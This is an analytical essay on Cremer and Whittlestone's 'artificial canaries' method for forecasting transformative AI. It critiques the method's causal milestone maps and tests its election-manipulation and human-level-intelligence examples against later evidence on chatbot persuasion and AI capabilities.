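# Cremer and Whittlestone's "Artificial Canaries": a method for early warning of transformative AI

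## Where the proposal came from and how the method works

"Artificial canaries" are early warning signs of transformative AI, meaning AI advances that could change society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. The name comes from the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposed a method for finding such signs in 2020 and expanded it in 2021. Users of the method first choose a target event, the development they want warning of. Experts then list milestones, which are capabilities and technical advances that seem to lie on the way to the target event, and draw a diagram of which milestones help bring about which others. A canary is a milestone whose achievement signals that many other milestones, or one decisive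 one, have become more likely.

The proposal grew out of criticism of expert surveys, which were then the usual way to forecast AI progress. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted twelve major surveys since 2006, five of them academic studies of experts. Survey researchers typically ask when some very advanced form of AI will arrive, and collect a range of dates or probabilities. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, list some familiar faults: ambiguous questions, a narrow idea of who counts as an expert, and respondents with no training in quantitative forecasting. Their main objection, which would apply even if the numbers were good, is that when one respondent answers 2035 and another 2080, nobody can tell from the dates why they disagree, what evidence would change either mind, or what a regulator should watch next year.

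Progress indices, such as the AI Index and the annual State of AI Report, have the opposite problem. They track many measures of what systems can do now but don't systematically rank them by what they suggest about future progress. Other forecasters saw this gap too. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of specialists what AI forecasting research should work on, the panel ranked making forecasts "action-guiding" among the highest priorities.

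### Etzioni's canaries and the papers that followed

Cremer and Whittlestone credit the canary metaphor to Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance who used it in a 2018 interview, and above all to Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who wrote "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization" for *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. Etzioni wanted signs that would come well before human-level AI. He proposed three canaries: AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, and AI doctors that approximate human doctors across a wide range of tasks. He ruled out the Turing test because a machine that passed it would already be at human level, and victories at games such as Go because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution.

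AI agents now formulate their own research problems. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) reports that in all five runs, an agent chose a question within a broad area set by Fujimura and produced a finished paper with no human research input. Self-driving cars are in routine commercial use. Waymo's driverless taxis are open in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, though Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that remote staff still intervene about four times per 100 rides in California. AI doctors have barely begun to practise on their own. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year trial, limited to topical acne treatments, in which a physician approves every prescription for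 the first 100 patients and, in later stages, reviews the system's decisions after they are made.

The Utah trial reflects what regulators permit as well as what software can do, and any canary that takes the form of a job will have the same problem. Etzioni also suggested a fourth possible canary, a substantive conversation on a rich topic, which chatbots have been able to hold for years.

Etzioni added that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to prepare before human-level AI. He gave no argument for this or for his choice of milestones. In *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know..."*, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that Etzioni was relying on intuition alone to guess the order in which technologies would come. The critic added that if the canaries were close to human-level AI, waiting for them to collapse would mean starting to prepare too late.

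Cremer and Whittlestone set out to replace the intuition with a procedure. Their first version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), won the best-paper award at a workshop on evaluating AI progress at that year's European Conference on AI. The longer article followed in February 2021 in the *International Journal of Interactive Multimedia and Artificial Intelligence*, which accepted it less than four weeks after receiving it. It included a second example, on election manipulation, and an argument that warnings should start public deliberation. Open Book Publishers reprinted it with little change as *Artificial Canaries* in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), so the method in circulation today is still the 2021 one, which Cremer and Whittlestone called a prototype.

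### The three steps

The first step is to collect milestones through expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgments by interview, survey or workshop. The organisers decide beforehand which kinds of knowledge are relevant to the target event. One such event is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Cremer and Whittlestone define as AI that matches an average adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. For HLMI, they would consult machine learning researchers, who know what current systems can and cannot do, along with developmental psychologists, philosophers, evolutionary biologists and animal cognition researchers. These other experts know something about the order in which abilities appear in children and animals, and that order may indicate which abilities depend on others.

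A mixed panel also guards against its members' blind spots. Cremer and Whittlestone noted in 2020 that machine learning researchers may overrate the importance of what they work on, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do.

The organisers ask experts about the limitations of current AI methods and restate each limitation as a milestone. If an interviewee complains that neural networks need too much data, "learning efficiently from little data" goes on the list. The organisers don't ask for the path to a future technology such as HLMI, because even a machine learning researcher could only speculate about it. The same researcher knows from daily work where present methods fail, and a psychologist can say which human capacities machines seem to lack. Cremer and Whittlestone built their own HLMI list this way from interviews with 25 experts. They suggest that,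 ideally, a survey of a much larger group would follow, to find out which milestones are widely agreed on.

Treating a limitation of current methods as a milestone assumes that the target event can't happen until the limitation is overcome. A Victorian engineer, asked what machines lacked that birds had, might well have listed flapping wings, but aeroplanes fly without them. The follow-up survey would not catch this kind of mistake if most of the field shared it.

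In the second step, the experts connect the milestones in a causal map. An arrow from A to B means at least that the experts believe progress on A helps progress on B. Cremer and Whittlestone let each study's organisers decide whether an arrow should mean something stronger, such as that A is *necessary* for B, and whether the experts can specify if the effect is linear. They care most about whether the experts see a connection at all, because the exercise is meant to make researchers' unstated assumptions explicit.

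Experts will draw different maps, but the method requires a single map. In the 2020 version, participants get brief training and split into groups with as wide a mix of expertise as possible, and each group draws a map. The organisers start the merged map from what the groups' maps have in common. Participants then work through the remaining disagreements in a mediated discussion and vote on any they cannot settle. The 2021 version also allows individuals to draw their own maps first, or the whole panel to draw a single map from the start.

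Voting can produce a map that no expert believes. If three experts consider three possible arrows, P→Q, Q→R and P→R, and each leaves out a different one, every arrow has a two-to-one majority. The merged map then contains all three arrows, although no expert drew all three, and P has two outgoing arrows, although only one expert gave it two. The mediated discussion is meant partly to prevent this, and it is probably the part of the procedure that most depends on a good chair.

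In the third step, the experts pick the canaries, which are milestones of two kinds. Some have many outgoing arrows, so progress on them should unlock progress in many places. Others are bottlenecks, which every route to some important later milestone must pass through. The 2021 article added the bottleneck criterion to the 2020 paper's arrow count. The experts and organisers decide how many arrows count as "many".

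Cremer and Whittlestone expect such milestones to exist because capabilities tend to arrive in sequence. They mention the theory that a musical protolanguage made grammar possible in early humans, and they note that multi-layered networks and stochastic gradient descent (the standard procedure for training them) arguably enabled fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. These examples make it plausible that some advances unlock many others, but they were chosen in hindsight and don't show that a panel could have identified such advances beforehand.

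### A worked example

An invented map illustrates how the two criteria work. Let X be the target event and A to G the milestones, with these arrows: A→B, A→C, A→D, G→D, B→E, C→E, D→E, E→F and F→X. Suppose one expert then persuades the rest that reaching B also helps in reaching C and D, which adds B→C and B→D.

| Milestone | Outgoing arrows | On every route to X? | Outgoing arrows after the addition |
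|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | No | 3 |
| B | 1 | No | 3 |
| C | 1 | No | 1 |
| D | 1 | No | 1 |
| E | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| F | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| G | 1 | No | 1 |

The arrow count makes A the canary on the original map, so a panel using the 2020 criterion would have watched A and ignored E and F, which have only one arrow each. However, A is not a bottleneck, because the route G→D→E→F→X bypasses it. Every route to X runs through both E and F.

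The two extra arrows give B as many as A, so the panel has a new canary although nothing about the technology has changed. An expert might now argue that A helps C and D only through B, and remove A→C and A→D as redundant. A would then have one arrow and B would be the only milestone with three, even though A still leads, directly or indirectly, to everything it led to before. The arrow count depends on whether experts draw indirect effects as separate arrows, so organisers would do well to settle that before the drawing starts.

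Identifying bottlenecks also depends on what an arrow means. If every arrow means "is necessary for", then D requires both A and G, E requires all of B, C and D, and so on up the map. All seven milestones are necessary, so the bottleneck test can't distinguish between them. If an arrow only means "helps", E is on every route that the experts drew, but X might still come about without it. The test works as intended only if the arrows into a milestone are alternative ways of reaching it and the experts have drawn every possible way, which is a demanding requirement for a map of future research.

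Choosing a canary also involves a trade-off between early warning and strong evidence. Progress on A, which is four arrows away from X, would give an early warning, but much could still prevent X. Progress on F, which is one arrow away, would be a far stronger sign but might leave hardly any time to act. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that the method assumes some lag between milestones, and that unlocking a canary could sometimes lead to very rapid progress on what follows. They suggest that later studies add estimates of timing to the maps.

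### Whether to put numbers on the arrows

Counting arrows treats weak and strong influences alike. The 2020 paper suggested addressing this with a fuzzy cognitive map, which the engineer Bart Kosko introduced in 1986. Each milestone in such a map has a value between 0 and 1 for how fully it is present, and each arrow can have a weight for how strong the influence is. A change in one value passes along the arrows to everything downstream.

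In the invented map, say the experts give A's three arrows a weight of 0.2 each and G→D a weight of 0.9. In the usual form of the calculation, the next value of D is

D_new = f(0.2 × A + 0.9 × G)

where f is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Repeating the calculation for every milestone carries the effect on to E, F and X, so a computer can simulate what a breakthrough on G would do to the rest. The ranking changes as well. A's outgoing weights add up to 0.6, and G, with its single arrow, now comes out ahead.

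Cremer and Whittlestone favoured these maps in 2020 because experts can use them to express imprecise and non-linear influences, and organisers can start with a plain diagram and add numbers later. Researchers in environmental science and strategic planning had already used them with some success. But Cremer and Whittlestone put no weights on their own HLMI map. Their interviewees had described limitations in abstract terms, and weights are likely to be less meaningful when milestones are more abstract.

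By 2021 Cremer and Whittlestone had stepped back from quantitative approaches, which their article neither excludes nor favours. They thought that for very high-level questions the numbers might add little and "communicate a false sense of certainty", but that weights could still help in narrower domains with more evidence. This seems reasonable, since experts who cannot agree on whether an arrow exists should not be choosing between weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for it. But leaving the weights out does not avoid the problem, because a panel that counts unweighted arrows in effect gives every arrow a weight of 1.

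### Are the maps too uncertain to guide anyone?

One objection is that nobody knows enough to draw these maps, so a list of canaries will depend on who took part in drawing them. Cremer and Whittlestone provide much of the support for this objection themselves. Their 2020 paper cites an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible, and it presents their own map as one of many possible ones. They expect poorly understood milestones to split into several smaller ones as research proceeds, and new arrows to turn ordinary milestones into canaries, as happened to B above. A wrong map could also do harm by focusing attention on an unimportant line of research while something else goes unwatched.

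Cremer and Whittlestone first reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Without a shared map, either nobody attempts anticipatory governance (preparing for a technology's effects before they arrive) or it relies on individual scholars' ad hoc estimates. Cremer and Whittlestone expect those estimates to be wrong more often than the considered view of a structured group. Researchers already rely on private maps when they choose between projects, so the method only makes them write those maps down.

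This assumes that pooling experts' judgments improves them on such questions. Pooling helps when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out. It helps much less when they make the same mistakes, as experts who have all learned from the same few successful systems may well do. The argument from private maps is also weaker than it looks, because a researcher choosing a project needs to see perhaps one step ahead, while a panel on HLMI has to foresee a long chain of steps. Forecasters can also extrapolate measured trends, so ad hoc judgment and inaction are not the only alternatives. The panel that Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted thought statistical methods more promising than judgmental ones, though it saw value in combining the two.

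They also reply that spending slightly too much on monitoring canaries that turn out to be false is better than missing the chance to anticipate a major impact. This may justify a low threshold for what counts as a canary.

A low threshold is reasonable if a warning leads only to monitoring. Restricting research on a capability, or bringing the public together to deliberate about it, is much more burdensome than keeping a database of publications on it, and after a few false alarms people may stop responding. Canaries are also meant to help rank candidates for scarce attention, and a low threshold makes them less useful for that. With a threshold of one arrow in the invented map, all seven milestones qualify. Nor does a low threshold protect against the worst kind of miss, in which the milestone that mattered was never on the map. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that even an accurate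 map carries a risk, because a good map of what unlocks what is also a research plan and could speed up the developments it was meant to warn of.

Neither reply shows that the maps are accurate, and Cremer and Whittlestone do not claim otherwise. They write that the only way to find out is to try the method and compare its predictions with later progress in AI research.

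## The election-manipulation example and the role of the public

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with two examples, the first of which is election manipulation. When they wrote, political campaigns and governments were already profiling voters on social media, sending them tailored advertising, and using automated accounts called social bots to spread misinformation. Researchers disagreed about whether any of this had changed the result of an election. Because these practices already existed, the target event is technical progress that makes election manipulation more effective or cheaper.

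To find out what is holding the manipulators back, Cremer and Whittlestone recommend that the organisers interview managers of online political campaigns, consultants who specialise in swaying opinion on social media, and government bodies that run fake accounts. They suggest that one likely answer is that social bots are poor at conversation. Voters often stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, which leaves it little time to influence them. Cremer and Whittlestone assume for the rest of the example that the interviewees named this as the main bottleneck.

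The organisers would then hold a workshop on language with machine learning researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists. Because the panel is so mixed, the whole group would draw a single causal map, voting where they could not agree, and then choose canaries from it. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest sentiment analysis as one canary, meaning software's ability to detect the attitude a text expresses. If this ability improved, regulators could monitor research on it or restrict access to it.

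Cremer and Whittlestone worked through this example as a thought exercise. They interviewed no campaign managers, held no workshop and drew no map, and they describe the results as only their own suggestions. Scoring sentiment analysis as a failed or successful forecast would therefore be unfair, but the choice is still worth comparing with later events because a real panel in 2021 could easily have made it too.

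A real study would also have had trouble with the interviews, because people who run covert operations have good reasons not to talk and consultants who sell influence benefit from exaggerating theirs. Cremer and Whittlestone also limit their question to the *technological* barriers that prevent full-scale manipulation, so their map might omit other barriers, such as voters' lack of interest in talking about politics.

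### How persuasive chatbots became

OpenAI released ChatGPT 21 months after the article appeared, and researchers soon began to measure how well such systems could change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

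The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so the thought exercise was right to treat conversation as important. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

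Chatbots also persuade better than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

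In another experiment, the same team let participants give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21. This is some evidence that chatbots can change behaviour as well as survey answers, although giving away a few pence of a bonus is very different from changing a vote.

Campaign advertising is a more direct comparison for elections. In the first of two experiments in Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a campaign video raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, when both effects are likely to be largest.

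### From persuasion to votes

All these figures come from people who agreed to a conversation, usually for pay. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such conversations, whether the change lasts until they vote, and whether it is large enough to alter their choice.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. By their estimate, political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, up to 10 points among opposition supporters, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*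 (2025).

A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign's chatbot draws 5% of the electorate (an invented figure) into a full conversation and moves each of them by 3 points. The average shift across all voters is then 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points, falling to about 0.05 a month later. That might decide a very close race, but not most races. The effect shrinks further over longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted participants from their 2026 study after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Campaigns could compensate by talking to people repeatedly or close to polling day, if people were willing to talk.

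Reaching voters also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) puts the simulated cost of persuading a voter with chatbots at $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to them, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It concluded that chatbots did not yet have substantially greater potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, mainly because exposure is hard to scale up. Chatbots have become more persuasive since then, but getting voters to talk to them is still difficult.

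The best recent evidence from a real election comes from the US midterms of November 2026. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that a growing number of campaigns were using chatbots to text voters. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording voters' concerns and sometimes trying to change their minds. Yet only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election, according to a Pew survey that Bode and Groome (2026) cite in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. People who asked chatbots about politics mostly wanted facts, such as the date of the election. These figures don't measure whether chatbots changed anyone's vote.

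Whether the target event has happened therefore depends on how one reads it. It has probably happened if cheaper persuasion is enough, but the evidence doesn't show that it has if manipulation must change election results. A panel that wanted to check its forecast later would have to choose a reading before drawing the map.

### Would sentiment analysis have given a warning?

Sentiment analysis is probably not a useful canary. Language models could already classify film reviews as positive or negative about as accurately as people before the article appeared, so scores on the standard tests had little room to improve. A regulator watching those tests in 2021 would have seen scores rise by fractions of a point when chatbots were about to improve enormously.

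Sentiment analysis and conversation also emerged together, in large models that developers trained to predict text in general. The example implies instead that engineers would have to perfect sentiment analysis before they could build an engaging bot. There was a hint in 2017 that text prediction could produce such abilities, when researchers at OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. A panel could have drawn an arrow from general text prediction to everything else on the map, but only if someone had thought of text prediction as a milestone. Interviewing campaign managers about the failings of their bots would have been unlikely to reveal it.

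Reading voters' attitudes doesn't seem to be what makes chatbots persuasive either. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, and trained others on details such as age and ideology. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. This isn't a direct test of sentiment analysis, since a chatbot might also use it to react to a voter's mood during the conversation. A technique closer to this used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade, given the conversation so far. It added 2.32 points for open-source models but also increased the number of factual claims they made, so responsiveness may not explain the gain.

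The supposed bottleneck has also changed. Cremer and Whittlestone worried about bots that could keep voters talking by passing for human. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and it still persuaded some of them. In the 2025 experiments, participants had to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven. People who want to talk to a chatbot don't need to mistake it for a person. Outside paid surveys, the harder problem is getting people to start a political conversation with one.

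Open-ended conversation, which is close to the fourth sign Etzioni suggested, might have been a better canary. But software that can converse well on any subject is already close to being a persuasive chatbot, so the lead time (the interval between the warning and the event) would have been short. General text prediction would have given an earlier warning, but of so many possible developments that a regulator concerned with elections could have done little with it.

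### The argument for public deliberation

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted canaries to do more than alert regulators. Their argument starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can steer a technology most easily before people and companies depend on it, but at that stage nobody knows much about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology may be very difficult to change. Anticipatory governance is an attempt to act in between, when an application is close enough to deployment for people to understand it but has not yet had its effects. A good canary would indicate when that period had begun.

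Developers also know far more than the public about what is coming. As Cremer and Whittlestone point out, only a few companies and government agencies can afford ambitious AI research, and some of them can lobby against regulation or classify their work. The people most likely to be harmed often have no representation in these organisations. Better information would help, but public attention and funding for deliberation are limited, so citizens can't examine every line of AI research. With a specific warning, they would know which line to examine now, and the organisers of deliberations could more easily decide whom to invite.

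The deliberation would be a participatory technology assessment (PTA), a structured process in which the public helps to judge a technology. In a citizens' jury, for example, organisers recruit a small group of people, often by lot, who hear from experts, question them, discuss the issue and make recommendations. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that non-experts often learn the technical background quickly and know things about using a technology that its designers may not. They admit that it is hard to say how well PTAs work, because researchers evaluate them against different goals.

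Cremer and Whittlestone's example of success is vTaiwan, an open consultation process that civic-minded programmers and the Taiwanese government set up in the mid-2010s. In its best-known case, about the taxi company Uber, participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements by other people and add their own, but they could not reply to one another. The software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted the statements that won support across the groups. Officials, taxi drivers and company representatives then discussed these statements in a public meeting, and the government drew on the points of agreement when it wrote new rules.

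Cremer and Whittlestone distinguish this kind of assessment from a consultation that merely helps to legitimise a technology already decided on. The difference is whether the participants' answer can still change the decision. A company that has built a product and signed up customers will find it hard to accept "no". Probably the strongest reason to link canaries with PTAs is that an early enough warning would let the public deliberate while refusal was still a realistic option.

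The Uber case doesn't show that this can be done, because Uber was already carrying passengers in Taiwan when the consultation began. Participants could draw on their own experience as passengers or drivers. A jury that met in 2021 because sentiment analysis had improved would have had no comparable experience and would have relied on experts to explain why the improvement mattered. A jury on chatbots in 2023 would have understood the subject much better, but chatbots were in wide use by then. Canaries can help organisers choose when to deliberate, but the public will still have less experience to draw on if it deliberates early.

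### Who chooses the event, and who has to respond?

In the basic procedure, experts draw the map and citizens join once there is a warning to discuss. By then, someone has already chosen the target event and therefore which harm to focus on. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that the method offers no guidance on how to find target events or choose between them. They suggest that citizens could raise the initial concerns, which experts would then turn into maps, and that a process with more interaction between the two groups might work better than their own.

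The 2026 midterms show how much the choice of target event matters. Some voters were asking ordinary chatbots for advice, and McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that some chatbots recommended candidates. In October, a fake video with links to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). Neither problem involves a social bot that keeps a voter talking. If the target event had been "voters rely on AI systems for election information", a panel would have asked about factual accuracy and the handling of sources, and would have chosen different canaries. Ordinary voters might have been as likely as experts to propose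 that event, since it concerns something they do themselves.

Even with the right target event and a good map, a canary doesn't commit anyone to a particular response, unlike the capability thresholds that some AI companies have since adopted. vTaiwan could not compel the government to follow its conclusions either, and Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that giving PTAs influence in representative democracies is an unsolved problem. They propose that AI companies, research groups and think tanks could run PTAs too. This would avoid waiting for governments, but a company that consults the public about its own product chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer, so the PTA could easily become the kind of legitimising exercise they warn against. Cremer and Whittlestone only "hypothesise" that well-designed PTAs would greatly improve on current AI governance.

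The US experience with persuasive chatbots gives some reason for doubt. Researchers published strong evidence of chatbots' ability to persuade in 2025, well before the midterms, and the press covered it widely. Bode and Groome report that in November 2026 the country still had no federal law on the use of AI in elections. At a meeting of researchers and policy experts shortly before the vote, the political scientist Lia Merivaki advised state and local governments to regulate it themselves.

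## The map of milestones towards human-level machine intelligence

For their second example, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Cremer and Whittlestone used real interviews to draw a map of milestones. Readers can compare these milestones with what AI systems have learned to do since.

### The interviews

In 2019 and early 2020, Cremer interviewed 25 experts about what was keeping deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, from reaching HLMI. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. The interviews were semi-structured. Cremer had some core questions, such as what deep learning would never be able to do, but adapted them to each person's expertise.

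She picked people with varied disciplines, seniority and employers because she wanted to collect arguments rather than measure how many experts held each view. The sample was narrow in other ways. She favoured people who were nearby or already familiar with the idea of HLMI, and most worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. All but two were white men. She also conducted and coded every interview herself, so no second reader checked how she sorted the arguments.

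The interviewees named 40 limitations of deep learning but disagreed about how serious they were. Optimists had seen how much progress came from more data and computing power, and thought reasoning and planning might emerge in larger versions of existing systems. Pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that scaling up was too inefficient to compensate.

Cremer traced the dispute to five open questions:

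- Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Does their ability to generalise justify optimism?
- Can they build causal models of the world, and do they need to?
- Will planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Does a system have to learn by intervening in a real environment?

Because Cremer asked about limitations, one of the most important views in the interviews, that larger networks may overcome most of them, never became a milestone. A limitation such as "neural networks are bad at grammar" converts easily into the milestone "grammar", but the prediction about larger networks doesn't name a capability that could be listed. The closest entry on the later list is "scalability", defined as handling new features *without* disproportionately more data, parameters or computing power. This definition reflects the pessimists' complaint about scaling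 rather than the optimists' prediction that larger networks may solve most of the problems.

### From 34 milestones to three canaries

The table in the canaries article has 34 entries, fewer than the 40 in Cremer's interview study. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map alone, without a panel, a mediated discussion or a vote. They call it "far from definitive". The map merges some of the table's entries, leaves out others (such as conscious perception) and adds boxes for problems like catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of old skills when it learns new ones.

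In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone chose the two milestones with the most outgoing arrows as canaries: "symbol-like representations" and flexible memory. In 2021 they renamed the first and added a third:

- **Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement.** Variable binding means attaching a symbol to a piece of information so that the system can reuse it, as algebra does with *x*. Disentanglement means separating an observation into components, such as an object's shape and colour, and recognising them in new combinations. This canary was supposed to unlock grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
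- **Flexible memory.** The system can store knowledge, retrieve it for use in a new task, and update it.
- **Positing unobservables.** The system can reason about things that are not visible features of a scene, such as a person's intentions.

They don't explain why they added the third. They may have done so because of the bottleneck criterion, which was also new in 2021, since they expected concept formation to help with positing unobservables, and positing unobservables to help with reasoning about causes.

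Flexible memory is the only canary whose arrows Cremer and Whittlestone explain one by one. An arrow leads into it from the first canary, because a system can't store everything it observes in full detail, so it needs compact, abstract representations. Five arrows lead out of it.

| Flexible memory should help with | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Reinterpretation (revising how the system reads old data, without retraining from scratch) | The system has to retrieve and alter what it stored |
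| Learning from dynamic data (a constantly changing stream) | It has to store, retrieve and modify old data as new data comes in |
| Continual learning (learning as new data is acquired) | The same |
| Brittle environments (complex settings where feedback is slow or unclear) | It has to remember past actions and rewards to improve its plans |
| Analogical reasoning | It has to compare new observations with earlier ones |

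Dynamic data and continual learning share one explanation because they are nearly the same ability. If a panel had merged them, flexible memory would have had four arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone also give stronger reasons than the arrows officially require. They write that an agent "must be able to" store and retrieve its past experience, which makes flexible memory necessary, not just helpful.

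### What happened to the milestones

An illustration by two authors can show the kinds of problems a full panel would face, but it cannot test the full method, because the method's main safeguard is deliberation among many experts.

The **grammar** milestone was already out of date when the article appeared. OpenAI had published GPT-3, which wrote fluent English, nine months earlier, in May 2020, after the interviews. By 2026, chatbots were out-arguing champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which would be hard to do without a command of grammar.

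**Reading comprehension**, the ability to follow themes, context and characters in long texts, is also routine for current models. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen, who writes about learning in humans and machines, takes for granted that a user can give a model an entire research paper and work with the model on the next paper. Cremer and Whittlestone do not say in their explanations which canary was supposed to unlock this milestone.

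**Mathematical reasoning** took longer. In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* that AI performed at the level of human experts in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. But most of the experts AISI interviewed still considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. This soon changed in mathematics, as models settled problems that had been open for decades.

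**Variable binding** is harder to date. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on short programs in which a variable could stand for a number or for another variable. To find the value of *c* in "*a* = 5, *b* = *a*, *c* = *b*", the network has to follow the chain back to 5. The chains were up to four steps long, and each program also contained irrelevant chains. The network first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chains systematically. It had no special mechanism for binding built in.

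So ordinary training can produce this canary, at least in a small artificial task. But language models had been writing grammatical prose for years by the time Wu and colleagues published their result. Perhaps those models had learned to bind variables first and nobody noticed, in which case the arrow to grammar was right but the canary was useless as a warning. Or perhaps they used shortcuts like the one in the middle phase. The published evidence is consistent with both explanations. A regulator in 2020 would have needed to look inside the models to tell which was true, because a network that uses a shortcut can also answer some questions correctly.

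Progress on **brittle environments** is mixed. AISI reported in 2025 that people still outperformed AI on tasks longer than a few hours, although the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software is fairly forgiving because an agent can run its code and see whether it works. In a messier trial that AISI describes, Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, and the model failed to make a profit.

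**Continual learning** has lagged furthest behind. A model doesn't remember earlier conversations unless it has notes to consult. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on the broad abilities that psychologists measure in people, including long-term memory storage, which it defines as the ability to continually learn new information. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of it, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Those models are now old, but in May 2026 Lampinen still described continual learning as an area where humans are clearly ahead.

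### When several milestones arrive together

The map implies that a breakthrough on representations leads, after a while, to better grammar, mathematics and memory. The advances on the language milestones seem instead to share a common cause. Developers trained larger models on more text, and the models improved at many things at once. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the full study behind AISI's findings, attribute much of the progress on AI's limitations to greater computing power for training and running models. Most of the people AISI interviewed expected scaling to be enough, so their views may favour this explanation, but the study also drew on the research literature. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), based on two years of testing, found rapid improvement in every domain it covered.

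A simplified model shows what this does to lead time. Suppose milestones A and B each arrive when training compute passes a certain threshold, that B needs *r* times as much compute as A, and that developers multiply their compute by *g* each year. Then

lead time = log *r* / log *g* years.

If B needs ten times as much compute as A and compute grows fourfold a year, A arrives about 1.7 years before B. If compute grows tenfold a year, the gap is one year. These numbers are invented, and the gaps apply only if developers release models continuously. In practice they release them in steps, so if a new model uses 20 times the compute of the last one and both thresholds fall between the two, A and B arrive on the same day.

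Cremer and Whittlestone conceded that some canaries might give little warning, but they had in mind canaries that quickly unlock what follows. If a canary A and a later milestone B instead share a common cause, A doesn't unlock B, so restricting research on A would not delay B.

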